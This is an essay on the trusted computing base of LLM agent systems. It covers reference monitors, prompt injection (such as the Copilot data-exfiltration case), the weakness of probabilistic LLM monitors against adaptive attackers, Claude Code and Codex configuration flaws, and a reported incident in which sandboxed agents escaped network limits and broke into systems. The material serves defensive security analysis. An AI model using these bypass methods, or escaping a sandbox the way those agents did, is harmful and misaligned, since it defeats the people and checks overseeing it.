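# The Trusted Computing Base of LLM Agent Systems

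## What a trusted computing base is, and the parts of an agent deployment

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components in a computer system whose failure or compromise can break a stated security guarantee, such as that one user cannot read another user's files. The guarantee holds even if components outside the TCB crash, contain bugs or belong to an attacker. The idea comes from work on military mainframes in the 1970s. It has become useful again for agents built on large language models (LLMs), in which a model pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools. An agent that reads a person's email or edits a company's code depends on software and services from many suppliers, and its users seldom know how many of these could harm them.

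The answer also depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they control and what the designers assume the attacker cannot do. For example, disk encryption protects against a thief who takes a laptop, but not against someone who sends its owner a malicious email.

### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, traces part of the demand to the Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified but occasionally secret. It wanted users with and without clearance to work on the same machines. The Air Force convened a panel of experts, and James Anderson (1972) set out its findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate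 account and the ability to write programs. Locked rooms and protected phone lines would not stop such a user, so the defence had to be in the part of the computer that controls what a program can access.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, an enforcement point that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. James Anderson argued that a monitor an attacker can alter protects nothing, that any programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard, and that nobody can know whether a monitor works in all cases if it is too big to examine.

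GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, failed this test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check, and testers had already broken into it.

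Two related principles recur in agent security. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Least privilege means giving each program or user only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage from a mistake or a takeover.

The term appears in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from MITRE, a research contractor to the US government. Nibaldi used it to mean all the access control mechanisms of an operating system taken together, and described the TCB as an implementation of the reference monitor. The appeal was that engineers who could show that the TCB enforces the policy would not have to prove anything about the rest of the system. Nibaldi therefore advised designers to keep any operation that was not strictly about security out of the TCB.

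The US Department of Defense (1985) made the term standard in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book, which first appeared in August 1983. Government evaluators used the criteria to grade commercial products from division D (minimal protection) up to division A (verified protection). The government and vendors invested heavily in this scheme and then, as Lipner recounts, largely abandoned it, but its vocabulary stayed in use.

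The Orange Book defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Some policies cover things that exist only in an application, such as an email or a payment, and for those the TCB includes application code as well as the operating system. Designers are supposed to build the TCB so that protection does not depend on anything outside it. The Department of Defense warned that when security is added to finished systems, "their TCB extends to cover much of the entire system".

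That warning applies to most agents. The 1985 definition starts from the parts that have a security job, and a library that formats dates has none. But if the library runs in the same process as a program that reads email, it can copy the email. For a deployment that wasn't designed around a TCB, the practical test is to ask whether each component could break the guarantee.

### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

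The word "trusted" misleads people because it is a compliment in ordinary speech. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sells key material to a Chinese diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

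Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, describes trusted components as "those that can hurt you" and says that TCBs "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". He would prefer security researchers to stop using the word "trust", because later uses, such as the marketing of "trusted computing" hardware, shifted its meaning from being relied on for security to deserving that reliance. Writers still confuse the two meanings. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the TCB as a component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence. Ideally that is true of a TCB, but a component belongs to the TCB because the system's security depends on it, even if an attacker can easily influence it.

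### One turn of the loop

An LLM on its own only takes in text and produces more text. The harness, the program that runs the LLM in a loop, turns that text into actions. Suppose a furniture company gives its support staff an email assistant, and an employee types, "Summarise this week's complaints about late deliveries and draft a reply to each."

The harness runs on the employee's laptop. It builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each available tool. It also loads a skill, which is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for the agent to follow. This skill covers the company's house style for replies. The harness uses libraries, which are ready-made code from other developers, to format and send the prompt. The prompt goes to an API router, an intermediary that forwards an agent's requests to one or more model providers.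 The company uses a router so that it can change models without rewriting its software. The model provider is the organisation that trains or serves the model, and its computers run the model on the prompt.

The reply travels back the same way. It contains a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. In this case, the call is for a search of the mailbox for "late delivery". The harness reads the call and takes the mailbox's access token from a credential store, where the company keeps its passwords and keys. It passes the call and the token to a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. The tool server searches the mailbox and returns a dozen messages. The harness adds them to the prompt and sends the full prompt, which now includes the customers' words, through the router to the provider again. The next reply may call for another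 search, or for a tool that saves or sends a draft. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Throughout, the laptop's operating system controls every file, process and network connection that the harness uses.

Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Without a standard, developers had to write separate code to connect each harness to each service. With MCP, the harness requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs, and the harness copies these into the prompt. The harness then sends the model's calls to the server in a fixed format.

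Tool descriptions are third-party text, and they have to affect what the model does, or it could not use the tools. Christodorescu and colleagues count both MCP descriptions and skills as instructions from outside, and compare them to the scripts that a web page loads from other sites. A browser can identify the address each script came from and restricts the script accordingly. In an agent's prompt, text from every source runs together, and its origin is hard to establish. Training a model to give some sources priority over others works only with some probability.

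This allows prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. Anyone who can email the furniture company can put text into the assistant's prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a real case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which an attacker sent the victim a message with hidden instructions. When the victim asked Copilot for a summary, Copilot searched for private data and hid it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. The attacker did not need the victim's password because Copilot already had access to the data.

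The Orange Book's glossary defines a precursor of this attack, the Trojan horse, as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate authorisations of whoever runs it. Its example is a program that makes a "blind copy" of a sensitive file for the program's author. A prompt injection gets the same result without any program. Prompt injections are difficult to filter out because agents are meant to follow new instructions as they work. For example, if a page about one software fault refers to a second fault, a good agent may go and read about both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

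### Two guarantees for the email assistant

The company's first guarantee is "no customer email leaves the company". Taken literally, it fails on the first turn, because the harness sends customers' messages to an outside provider. It could hold if it instead said that no text from a customer's email reaches anyone outside the company except that customer, the router and the provider, and that those two firms use the text only to answer the request. The second guarantee is "no email is deleted without approval".

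We assume that the attacker fully controls one component, that the others work as their makers intended, and that the mailbox token permits reading, sending and deleting. The assistant can send mail unsupervised, but before any message is deleted, the harness displays it and waits for the employee's click.

| Component, if malicious | Could it leak customer email? | Could it delete email without approval? |
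|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes: it controls memory, files and the network | Yes: it can use the token or fake the click |
| Harness | Yes: it holds every message in plain text | Yes: it can skip the approval step |
| Libraries | Yes: they run inside the harness, with its rights | Yes, for the same reason |
| Credential store | Yes: it can pass the mailbox token to an outsider | Yes: the token permits deletion |
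| Email tool server | Yes: it handles every message it fetches | Yes: it receives the token |
| Skill | Yes: through its instructions or its code | Only through code that runs with the harness's rights |
| API router | Yes: it can copy prompts and alter replies | No: a forged deletion call still meets the approval step |
| Model provider | Yes: it receives every prompt | No, for the same reason |
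| Model | Yes: it can output a call that sends mail to anyone | No, for the same reason |

For the first guarantee, then, the TCB includes every part of the deployment, and it grows with each addition. Suppose the company connects a second tool server to track parcels. This server receives only tracking numbers, never a customer's message. But its descriptions and results go into the prompt, so a malicious version could include an instruction to forward the mailbox somewhere. If the model's next reply follows that instruction, the harness will carry it out. Published designs differ on whether to count the model as trusted, but it must be trusted in this assistant because nothing checks its output before mail is sent.

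The second guarantee has a smaller TCB because the check sits in the harness, outside the model. The model, the provider, the router and the parcel server can each cause a deletion request to appear on the employee's screen, but none of them can approve it. The guarantee covers only whether the employee approved the request, not whether they read it. It depends on complete mediation, which means that every deletion must pass through the approval step. If the harness also offered a tool that runs arbitrary commands on the laptop, a forged call to that tool might find the token and delete mail without approval, and every "no" in the table would become doubtful.

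Least privilege can shrink the set further. The company could issue a token that permits reading and sending but not deleting. No component could then delete anything with the assistant's token, and the guarantee would depend mainly on the mail host, which enforces the token's limits and which the company relied on before it had an assistant. The operating system stays in the set because the employee's ordinary mail program runs on the same laptop with full rights. The assistant would also be unable to delete mail when the employee wants it to. Restricting the token does much less for the first guarantee, because the assistant must read customers' email to be useful, and doing so exposes the text to nearly every component in the table.

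An administrator can choose permissions in advance for a narrow job like this one, but doing so is harder for an open-ended agent. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The least privilege for that task is access to one page and one comment box, which nobody could have known before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the prompt may already contain text that a stranger wrote on the page.

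## What published designs say must be trusted

Five papers from December 2025 to October 2026 set out what an agent system has to trust. Two are surveys. Christodorescu and colleagues apply the principles of computer security to agents, and *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge", classifies attacks on agents. The other three describe systems that the researchers built. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime, the software an agent runs inside, for agents that load skills and write new tools as they work. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) links a series of security checks so that a request cannot change unnoticed between one check and the next. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory against malicious entries. The table's entries for PerMIT come from its threat model and the assumptions behind its proofs.

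| Paper | Guarantee | Inside the TCB | Outside the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christodorescu and colleagues, December 2025 | Every request obeys the security policy | Operating system kernel, reference monitor and, in current agents, the model | Components that must ask the monitor for access; outside content |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun, March 2026 | The security of the system as a whole | Model weights and system prompt; the sandboxes and validators around tools; secret storage; the search index of private documents | User input, outside content, output from tools and plugins |
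| Zhang, June 2026 | New tools never bring new authority over existing resources, or new places to send data | The runtime, Python interpreter, storage and host operating system; the database administrator; the human who approves an action; the graphical interface, if switched on | Model output, skills, code the agent writes, files it reads, replies from remote services |
| Zheng and Yang, September 2026 | No outside effect without a complete and current authorisation | The policy; the list of which component may do what; the verifier; the gateways that carry out actions; signing keys and the process for issuing them | The model, outside content, most components between the first input and the final check |
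| Jiang and colleagues, October 2026 | A value from untrusted memory reaches a sensitive tool only after someone confirms it | The harness, its labels for where data came from, the confirmation display, and whoever confirms | Tool output, web pages, files, and the agent's own model |

### The interpreter, the keys, the policy and the approver

Zhang's list is the most detailed about ordinary software. It includes the Python interpreter, because a tampered one could skip the runtime's permission checks. It also includes anyone with direct access to the database, who could rewrite the record of what the agent did. If the operator turns on the graphical interface, the list also includes that interface and all the packages it depends on.

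Zheng and Yang also wrote their prototype in Python, but they don't list the interpreter as trusted. They assume instead that the attacker cannot modify the verifier's code or break the operating system's isolation around it. Their trusted core is about 1,500 lines, small enough for a person to read and check, as James Anderson wanted in 1972, but the interpreter and operating system it runs on are too large for that.

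Signing keys matter in *CONTINUITY* because each component signs what it passes on. For example, a policy check might approve a payment to "merchant 9", after which an adapter looks up that merchant's bank account. A compromised adapter could put in the attacker's account and sign the result. The signature would be valid, since it only proves who produced the message. Zheng and Yang therefore require a second signed record, from a trusted directory of merchants and accounts. Someone who steals the adapter's key can impersonate the adapter but can't forge the directory's record. Stealing a root key, which signs the original grant of authority, is much worse because it defeats every guarantee that rests on that grant. The directory is also in the TCB, because the verifier can check that the directory signed an entry but not that the account belongs to the merchant.

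Zheng and Yang list the policy among the components that must be trusted, and so does *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up to the December 2025 paper. Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha worked on both the follow-up and the earlier paper. Even a monitor that works perfectly can't prevent harm that the policy allows. If the furniture company's policy lets the email assistant write to any address, the monitor will allow an email that leaks a customer's complaint to a stranger. According to the follow-up, systems that turn a user's request into a formal policy typically use an LLM to do it and don't verify the result. That LLM is then in the TCB, even if the model that does the task is not.

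Zhang counts the human operator as trusted at the moment the runtime accepts their approval. Whether an approver belongs in the TCB depends on the wording of the guarantee. A careless approval by the employee using the email assistant doesn't break "no email is deleted without approval", but it can easily break "no email that the company needs is deleted".

*PerMIT* relies more on its approver, which is a person or a second LLM, than the other designs do. The agent's model receives an untrusted memory only as an opaque reference. To use the content, it has to go through a gate that shows the approver the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that untrusted memory can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the gate displays. The proof assumes that the source labels are right, that stored entries never change and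 that the display is faithful.

Once someone using this system has approved a value for a tool, the agent can send that value to the tool again in other tasks without asking. In the version with shared memory, an entry that enough users have approved becomes available to everyone else without further checks, so one user's TCB comes to include strangers. Jiang and colleagues prove that a poisoned entry is less likely to be shared this way as the community grows, but the proof depends on assumptions about how accurate the approvers are and how many identities an attacker can control.

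### Is the model inside or outside?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun put the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) in the TCB. In the same passage, they call the LLM an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before running. Zhang trusts neither model output nor skills to enforce policy.

Some of this conflict comes from the word "untrusted". Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean untrustworthy, since they tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Under the NSA's definitions, a component can be both trusted and untrustworthy, but a guarantee is weak if it depends on a component that the designers expect to fail.

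Stating the guarantee settles most of the remaining questions about what must be trusted. For example, the guarantee might be that the agent never deletes a file outside its project folder. If a sandbox blocks every such deletion, the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, even if the model has been tampered with, so the weights don't need to be trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this position, and its security argument is meant to hold even if someone has planted a backdoor in the model.

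Dehghantanha and Homayoun include "the agent follows its operator's goals and not an attacker's" among the things to protect. No sandbox can enforce that. Anyone who alters the weights or the system prompt can break it directly, so both belong in the TCB. The contradiction in their survey comes from using one list for both kinds of guarantee. Zhang avoids it by claiming less. *Agent libOS* claims to control what the agent can do after untrusted text changes the model's plan, but not to prevent that change.

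There is some evidence that a design can leave the model out of the TCB. Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks in which they assumed the attacker already controlled the model, and none caused a harmful effect. The same attacks succeeded 65.6% of the time against the strongest of several designs that lacked some of the checks. However, Zheng and Yang chose the faults themselves and kept the TCB intact, so they did not measure how hard it would be to compromise.

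Naming the guarantee helps less when the agent's task requires an action that could cause harm. The email assistant, for example, must reply to customers. A monitor can ensure that each reply goes only to the customer who complained, but the model writes the text and could include another customer's complaint. The company must then trust the model or check the content another way, such as with information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks flows that a policy forbids.

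The same distinction explains why Christodorescu and colleagues called the model "a major part of the TCB" in December 2025, while the follow-up calls it an untrusted component. The earlier paper describes the agents people were using, many of which relied on the model to refuse malicious instructions. The later one mainly describes how engineers should build agents, though its appendix still counts the model in Microsoft 365 Copilot as part of that product's TCB.

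### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that relying on a model makes the TCB probabilistic. They compare this with the NX ("no-execute") bit, a processor feature that marks an area of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. Other defences rely on that guarantee. A model trained to treat part of its prompt as data will do so only with some probability, which depends on what the prompt contains.

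They give three reasons why this undermines security. A monitor that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time leaves the other 1% for attackers to exploit. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software will always enforce a policy, but they cannot prove this for an LLM. And LLMs represent text as points in a continuous space, without the clear boundaries of a processor's instruction set, so attackers can use automated search to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

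The 99% monitor will probably fail against an attacker who can make many attempts. If attempts are independent, it stops all of *n* attempts with probability 0.99^*n*. For 100 attempts this is about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The attacker has better than even odds after 69 attempts. With a 99.9% monitor, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%, and if each attempt is an email, 1,000 of them cost very little to send.

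Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification. A deterministic monitor that rejects an email once will reject the same email all 100 times. Failures also tend to cluster, since a monitor that misses an attack disguised as a legal notice will probably miss similar ones. If an attacker sends 100 near-copies of one message, the chance of success could be much closer to 1% than to the 63% that independence implies.

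But an attacker who adapts may do much better than 63%. Christodorescu and colleagues write that "determined and patient attackers can always find a bypass". The 99% is an average over some set of test attacks, and real attackers don't have to pick from that set at random. They can reword a message after each refusal. If they can get their own copy of the product, they can practise on it until a message works, then send only that message to the target. The same message may work on everyone else who uses the monitor.

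Making the model deterministic wouldn't solve this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a changed input can still fool a deterministic model. A second monitor also helps less than it would if monitors failed independently. Two independent monitors that each catch 99% of attacks would both miss only one in 10,000, which would cut the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts to about 1%. But the paper cites research in which attackers optimised one input against a model and another against the model guarding it, then combined them to get past both.

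Cryptography is probabilistic too, because someone could guess a secret key by luck. But cryptographers can calculate a limit on that chance, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they believe, and the limit applies to every attacker with a given amount of computing power. Nobody has a comparable limit for an LLM that enforces a policy. An LLM monitor is still worth having because it stops many attacks, but it can't support a guarantee on its own.

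Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic TCB. They suggest correcting the model with reliable facts from elsewhere. For example, SkillFence, a defence for voice assistants, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct the assistant when it misunderstands a request. Other designs, including Kairos, Trinity and AgentKernel, put the monitor outside the agent.

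### Which attackers can reach which components

A TCB also has to suit the attackers it will face. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five classes.

| Attacker | What they control at the start | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Their own messages and links to the agent | The model, through the prompt; tools and data only if the model makes the calls |
| Malicious content provider | A web page, document or other data that the agent reads | The same, without ever using the agent; also its memory and search index, if it stores the content |
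| Supply-chain attacker | A library, plugin, model file or database that the system depends on | Whatever that component can reach, often with the agent's own privileges |
| Insider or developer | Configuration, system prompt, secrets or private documents | Nearly everything, including the sandbox and the logs, which they can switch off |
| Compromised service | An outside service that the agent uses, such as email or cloud storage | The data in that service; the model, through the service's replies |

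External attackers and malicious content providers have to act through the model, so a design that treats the model as untrusted and checks its calls is well suited to stopping them. It is much less effective against a supply-chain attacker or an insider, who may control the checks.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose privilege-escalation distance as a measure of how exposed a system is. It is the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action, on a graph of which parts of the system can influence which others. In the email assistant, a customer's message enters the prompt, the prompt influences the model, and the model's call sends mail, so the distance is three. A malicious library inside the harness can send mail itself, so its distance is one. In its basic form, the measure treats every step as equally difficult. This makes the email assistant look safer than it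 is, because nothing stops a malicious message at any of the three steps.

The five classes omit two potential attackers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge the risk of attacks on closed model providers but treat them as out of scope. The furniture company can't ignore that risk, because its provider receives every prompt. The classes also omit the model itself, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as a potential attacker of the TCB.

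The paper cites an incident that OpenAI described in 2026. OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, and had disabled some of the models' own safeguards. The agents could still use a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used it to communicate with each other and send requests to the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The package service was in the TCB for "sandboxed agents cannot reach the internet" because it could break that guarantee.

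Christodorescu and colleagues also sorted 11 real attacks on agents by the security principles each violated. Most violated more than one. Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Amp in the table below are coding agents.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data goes only where the policy allows | 11 | All |
| Least privilege | Components have only the permissions they need | 6 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Devin (twice), Cursor, Claude Code, a computer-use agent |
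| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, DeepSeek, command-line tools |
| TCB tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the TCB | 2 | ChatGPT's memory feature, Amp |
| Human weak link | The design allows for human mistakes | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, a computer-use agent |

These counts are rough. For instance, the authors name four principles in their description of the Cursor attack but mark only two in their table. Information flow covers all 11 partly because they define it broadly, using it both for leaks of private data and for the agent's mistake of accepting instructions from an unknown source.

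The sample is also narrow. Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, originally published ten of the 11 attacks. All 11 used prompt injection, and none started with a poisoned library, a stolen credential or a dishonest supplier, which may be why so few involved tampering with the TCB.

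## The harness: configuration files in Claude Code

An attacker who can go through the harness doesn't need to mislead the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that made this possible. Donenfeld and Vanunu work at Check Point Research, part of a security company, and published on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws.

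A developer normally starts Claude Code inside a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and its history. The harness runs with the developer's permissions, so it can reach files outside that folder, including keys for other systems. Because developers often download repositories from strangers, Claude Code displays a dialog when it starts in a new folder, where the developer has to confirm that they trust the folder.

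The repository can also contain settings files for Claude Code, so that everyone on a team who copies it gets the same tools and automatic checks. But anyone who can change the repository can change these settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that reviewers tend to see such files as metadata and check them less carefully than code.

### The three flaws

The first flaw involved hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, for example to format the code after each edit. A repository's settings could define a hook that ran as soon as a session started. The trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", and the harness normally asked before running a command. But once the developer had accepted the dialog, the hook's command ran without further warning.

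Anthropic responded with a dialog that warned more clearly about running commands, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to bypass it. They found one in the settings for tool servers, many of which run on the developer's own machine. The harness starts these local servers with a command that the repository can supply. The developer was supposed to approve the servers first, but the repository's settings could mark its own servers as approved. The command then ran while the trust dialog was still on the screen.

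The third flaw exposed the developer's API key, the secret that identifies a customer to Anthropic. A setting in the repository could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code made several requests before the developer had answered the dialog, and each one included the key, so a malicious repository could send the key to an attacker. Anthropic lets teams group their keys in a shared workspace, and one stolen key was enough to read, delete or add files there, including colleagues' files.

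| Flaw | Identifier | Severity (out of 10) | Reported | Fixed | First safe version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran without separate approval | None | 8.7 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 | The trust dialog gave a stronger warning |
| Tool servers started before consent | CVE-2025-59536 | 8.7 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 | No server from the repository starts before approval |
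| API key left before consent | CVE-2026-21852 | 5.3 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 | No request goes out before the developer accepts the dialog |

The identifiers are entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. The dates come from Check Point. The Hacker News, which lists the scores and versions, dates each fix to the following month.

The third flaw's score is low partly because of what the scoring system counts. According to GCVE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), the score of 5.3 is based on a low loss of confidentiality, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated that loss as high and gave the flaw 7.5 under an older version of the system. Neither score includes damage to other systems, such as the team's shared files. According to the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew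 of no exploitation when the entry appeared in January 2026.

### Acting before asking

The trust dialog is meant to support a guarantee such as "nothing in a repository runs, or redirects a credential, until the developer agrees". The harness is in the TCB for this guarantee by design, since it displays the dialog and enforces the answer. The second and third flaws also brought in the repository's settings files and everyone who could write one: the project's contributors, anyone who stole a contributor's password, or the stranger who published the project. These people became trusted through a convenient way to share settings and the order of the startup steps, without anyone at Anthropic or in the affected teams deciding to trust them.

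If the trust dialog appears after the harness has begun to act on the settings, some actions escape the check, so the dialog is not a reference monitor in James Anderson's sense. The second flaw also let the repository tamper with the check by approving its own servers. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a later flaw (CVE-2026-33068) that let a repository's settings make Claude Code skip the trust dialog completely. Anthropic fixed it in March 2026, in version 2.1.53.

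A harness can safely read the files before the user decides whether to trust the folder, as long as it only displays what it finds until then. *Trusted Folders* describes a dialog for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that depends on this early reading. The harness scans the folder and shows the user which commands, hooks, skills and tool servers it would load, with warnings about dangerous settings. The feature is off by default.

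That rule is hard to keep because a harness starts other programs that have their own settings. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found that Claude Code ran Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, before showing the dialog. Git also reads settings from the repository, and some of them name programs for Git to run. Version 2.0.34 no longer ran the Git command Nizry first used, but version 2.0.50 still ran five others before consent, and one of them led to the same result. Nizry also found two of Claude Code's own settings, one of them for hooks, that could run commands before the dialog. Anthropic had fixed these problems by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

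Earlier versions of Microsoft's VS Code and JetBrains' code editors had the same weakness with Git, so the danger was already known. Almost a year later, Anthropic was still changing Claude Code so that more steps waited for the trust check. Anthropic (2026) reports in its changelog that a code review command has checked trust before running Git since 30 October. Since 6 November, when a developer adds a second folder to a session, Claude Code has waited for that folder's own trust dialog before registering any plugin sources the folder lists.

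### The same problem in other coding agents

Check Point had found a similar flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, showed that a file in a repository could make Codex load its configuration from that repository and start any tool servers listed there without asking. OpenAI learned of the flaw on 7 August 2025 and released a fix on 20 August, in version 0.23.0, which stops repositories from redirecting Codex this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8. It lists 0.23.0 as vulnerable, but Check Point tested that version and found that the fix worked.

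Adversa AI, a security company, compared four coding agents in May 2026: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four could start a repository's own tool servers as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog, and the user only had to press Enter because "yes" was the default. Gemini CLI named the servers, Cursor CLI warned that there were some without listing them, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI did not mention them.

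The pattern is general, but it includes actions both before and after consent. Claude Code and Codex each had flaws that let a repository act before consent, and their makers treated these as bugs and fixed them. What a repository may do after consent is a design choice, and the vendors have mostly defended theirs.

Codex has become stricter about hooks. According to the timeline in *Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026), version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks, and since version 0.129.0 Codex has skipped each hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition. But Datadog Security Labs tested version 0.143.0 and found that this review doesn't cover the contents of files the hook refers to. Tool servers get no second review, so a trusted repository can still run code before the user types anything. Datadog got the same result in Claude Code 2.1.185 by having a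 repository's settings substitute another program for Git.

When companies run coding agents on servers to review each pull request (a proposed change to a project), nobody is there to answer a consent dialog. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI trusted every folder when run this way. Google now requires the operator to declare the folder trusted. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the advisory for this automatic trust and a related flaw, carries the maximum severity of 10.0. Anthropic, by contrast, does not verify trust in non-interactive runs, according to its documentation from August 2026. In Adversa AI's test of Anthropic's official tool for GitHub, a tool server defined in the repository read the secrets on the review server and sent them out. On a public project, anyone could add such a definition by opening a pull request.

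### What a click on "trust" covers

Anthropic treats the decision to trust a folder as the security boundary. It declined Adversa AI's report because it considers accepting the trust dialog to be consent to the project's whole configuration. It gave a similar answer to a researcher at Immersive Labs, a security training company, who had trusted a repository and then switched to a stranger's pull request. When the researcher opened Claude Code, a tool server defined in the pull request started at once. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) (RCE is remote code execution) quotes Anthropic's reply that such a change is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". Anthropic compared this to VS Code, which also doesn't ask again when the contents of a trusted folder change. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that one approval also covers all later changes in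 Codex and Gemini CLI, and that the vendors consider this intended.

Good reasons support this position. Developers who trust a project usually build it and run its tests, which executes code from the repository anyway, so blocking the settings files would close off only some of the ways that code can run. A fixed boundary also gives vendors a clear way to tell a bug from a feature. More dialogs might not help, because people stop reading them. Anthropic lists measures against "prompt fatigue" among Claude Code's protections.

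Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where to put the boundary, but argues that users cannot give informed consent at that boundary. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's tool servers could run code and offered to open the project without them. The newer dialog reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and states that Claude Code can read, edit and execute files "here", although a tool server can reach everything in the user's account. Anthropic had fixed the first Check Point flaw by making the warning clearer, so this change removed much of the fix.

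Adversa AI also found the warnings inconsistent. If a repository tries to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" as the default. It shows no such warning when a repository approves its own tool servers, though those servers run outside any sandbox and without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence. By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, though some sessions skip it.

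Adversa AI didn't run a user study, so its view of what people understand by "trust this folder" is a plausible guess. Better evidence shows that even a careful decision goes out of date. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that uses a stolen GitHub token to add settings files for coding agents to every repository the victim can change. The files run a program that steals more credentials. In June 2026 the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* counted 123 repositories containing a related worm's Claude Code and Gemini CLI files. A developer who had trusted one of these projects months earlier had judged it correctly at the time, and the dialog would not normally appear again. The Hades worm also planted settings for VS Code, so following VS Code's example is not much of a defence.

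Anthropic's boundary therefore ensures that nothing from a repository runs before the developer agrees to trust it, provided that the harness enforces that order. The boundary alone cannot ensure that no stranger's code runs on the developer's machine, because that also depends on the developer's judgement and on everyone who can later change the repository. The TCB for that guarantee includes them all.

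Immersive Labs suggests that the harness should store a fingerprint of each settings file when the user grants trust, then ask again if a file changes, and name the file. Immersive Labs admits that some users would still click through. Another option is to make refusal less disruptive. Gemini CLI and Bob, IBM's coding agent, can work in an untrusted folder with the folder's settings and tool servers disabled, as IBM's *Workspace trust* describes for Bob. According to Immersive Labs, a developer who refuses to trust a folder in Claude Code can't use the tool in that folder.

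Adversa AI's main proposal, which depends less on anyone's judgement, is that Claude Code should ignore a repository's attempts to approve tool servers or tool calls. It would accept such approvals only from the user's own settings, an administrator or the command that starts the program. Anthropic already restricts several other settings in this way. Each developer would have to approve the team's servers once, but a file in a stranger's repository could no longer approve servers. Companies can enforce most of this now through centrally managed settings, which override anything in the repository. The project's own code would still run when the agent built or tested it. Limiting the damage from that requires a sandbox, and Claude Code has an optional one for the shell commands the agent runs.

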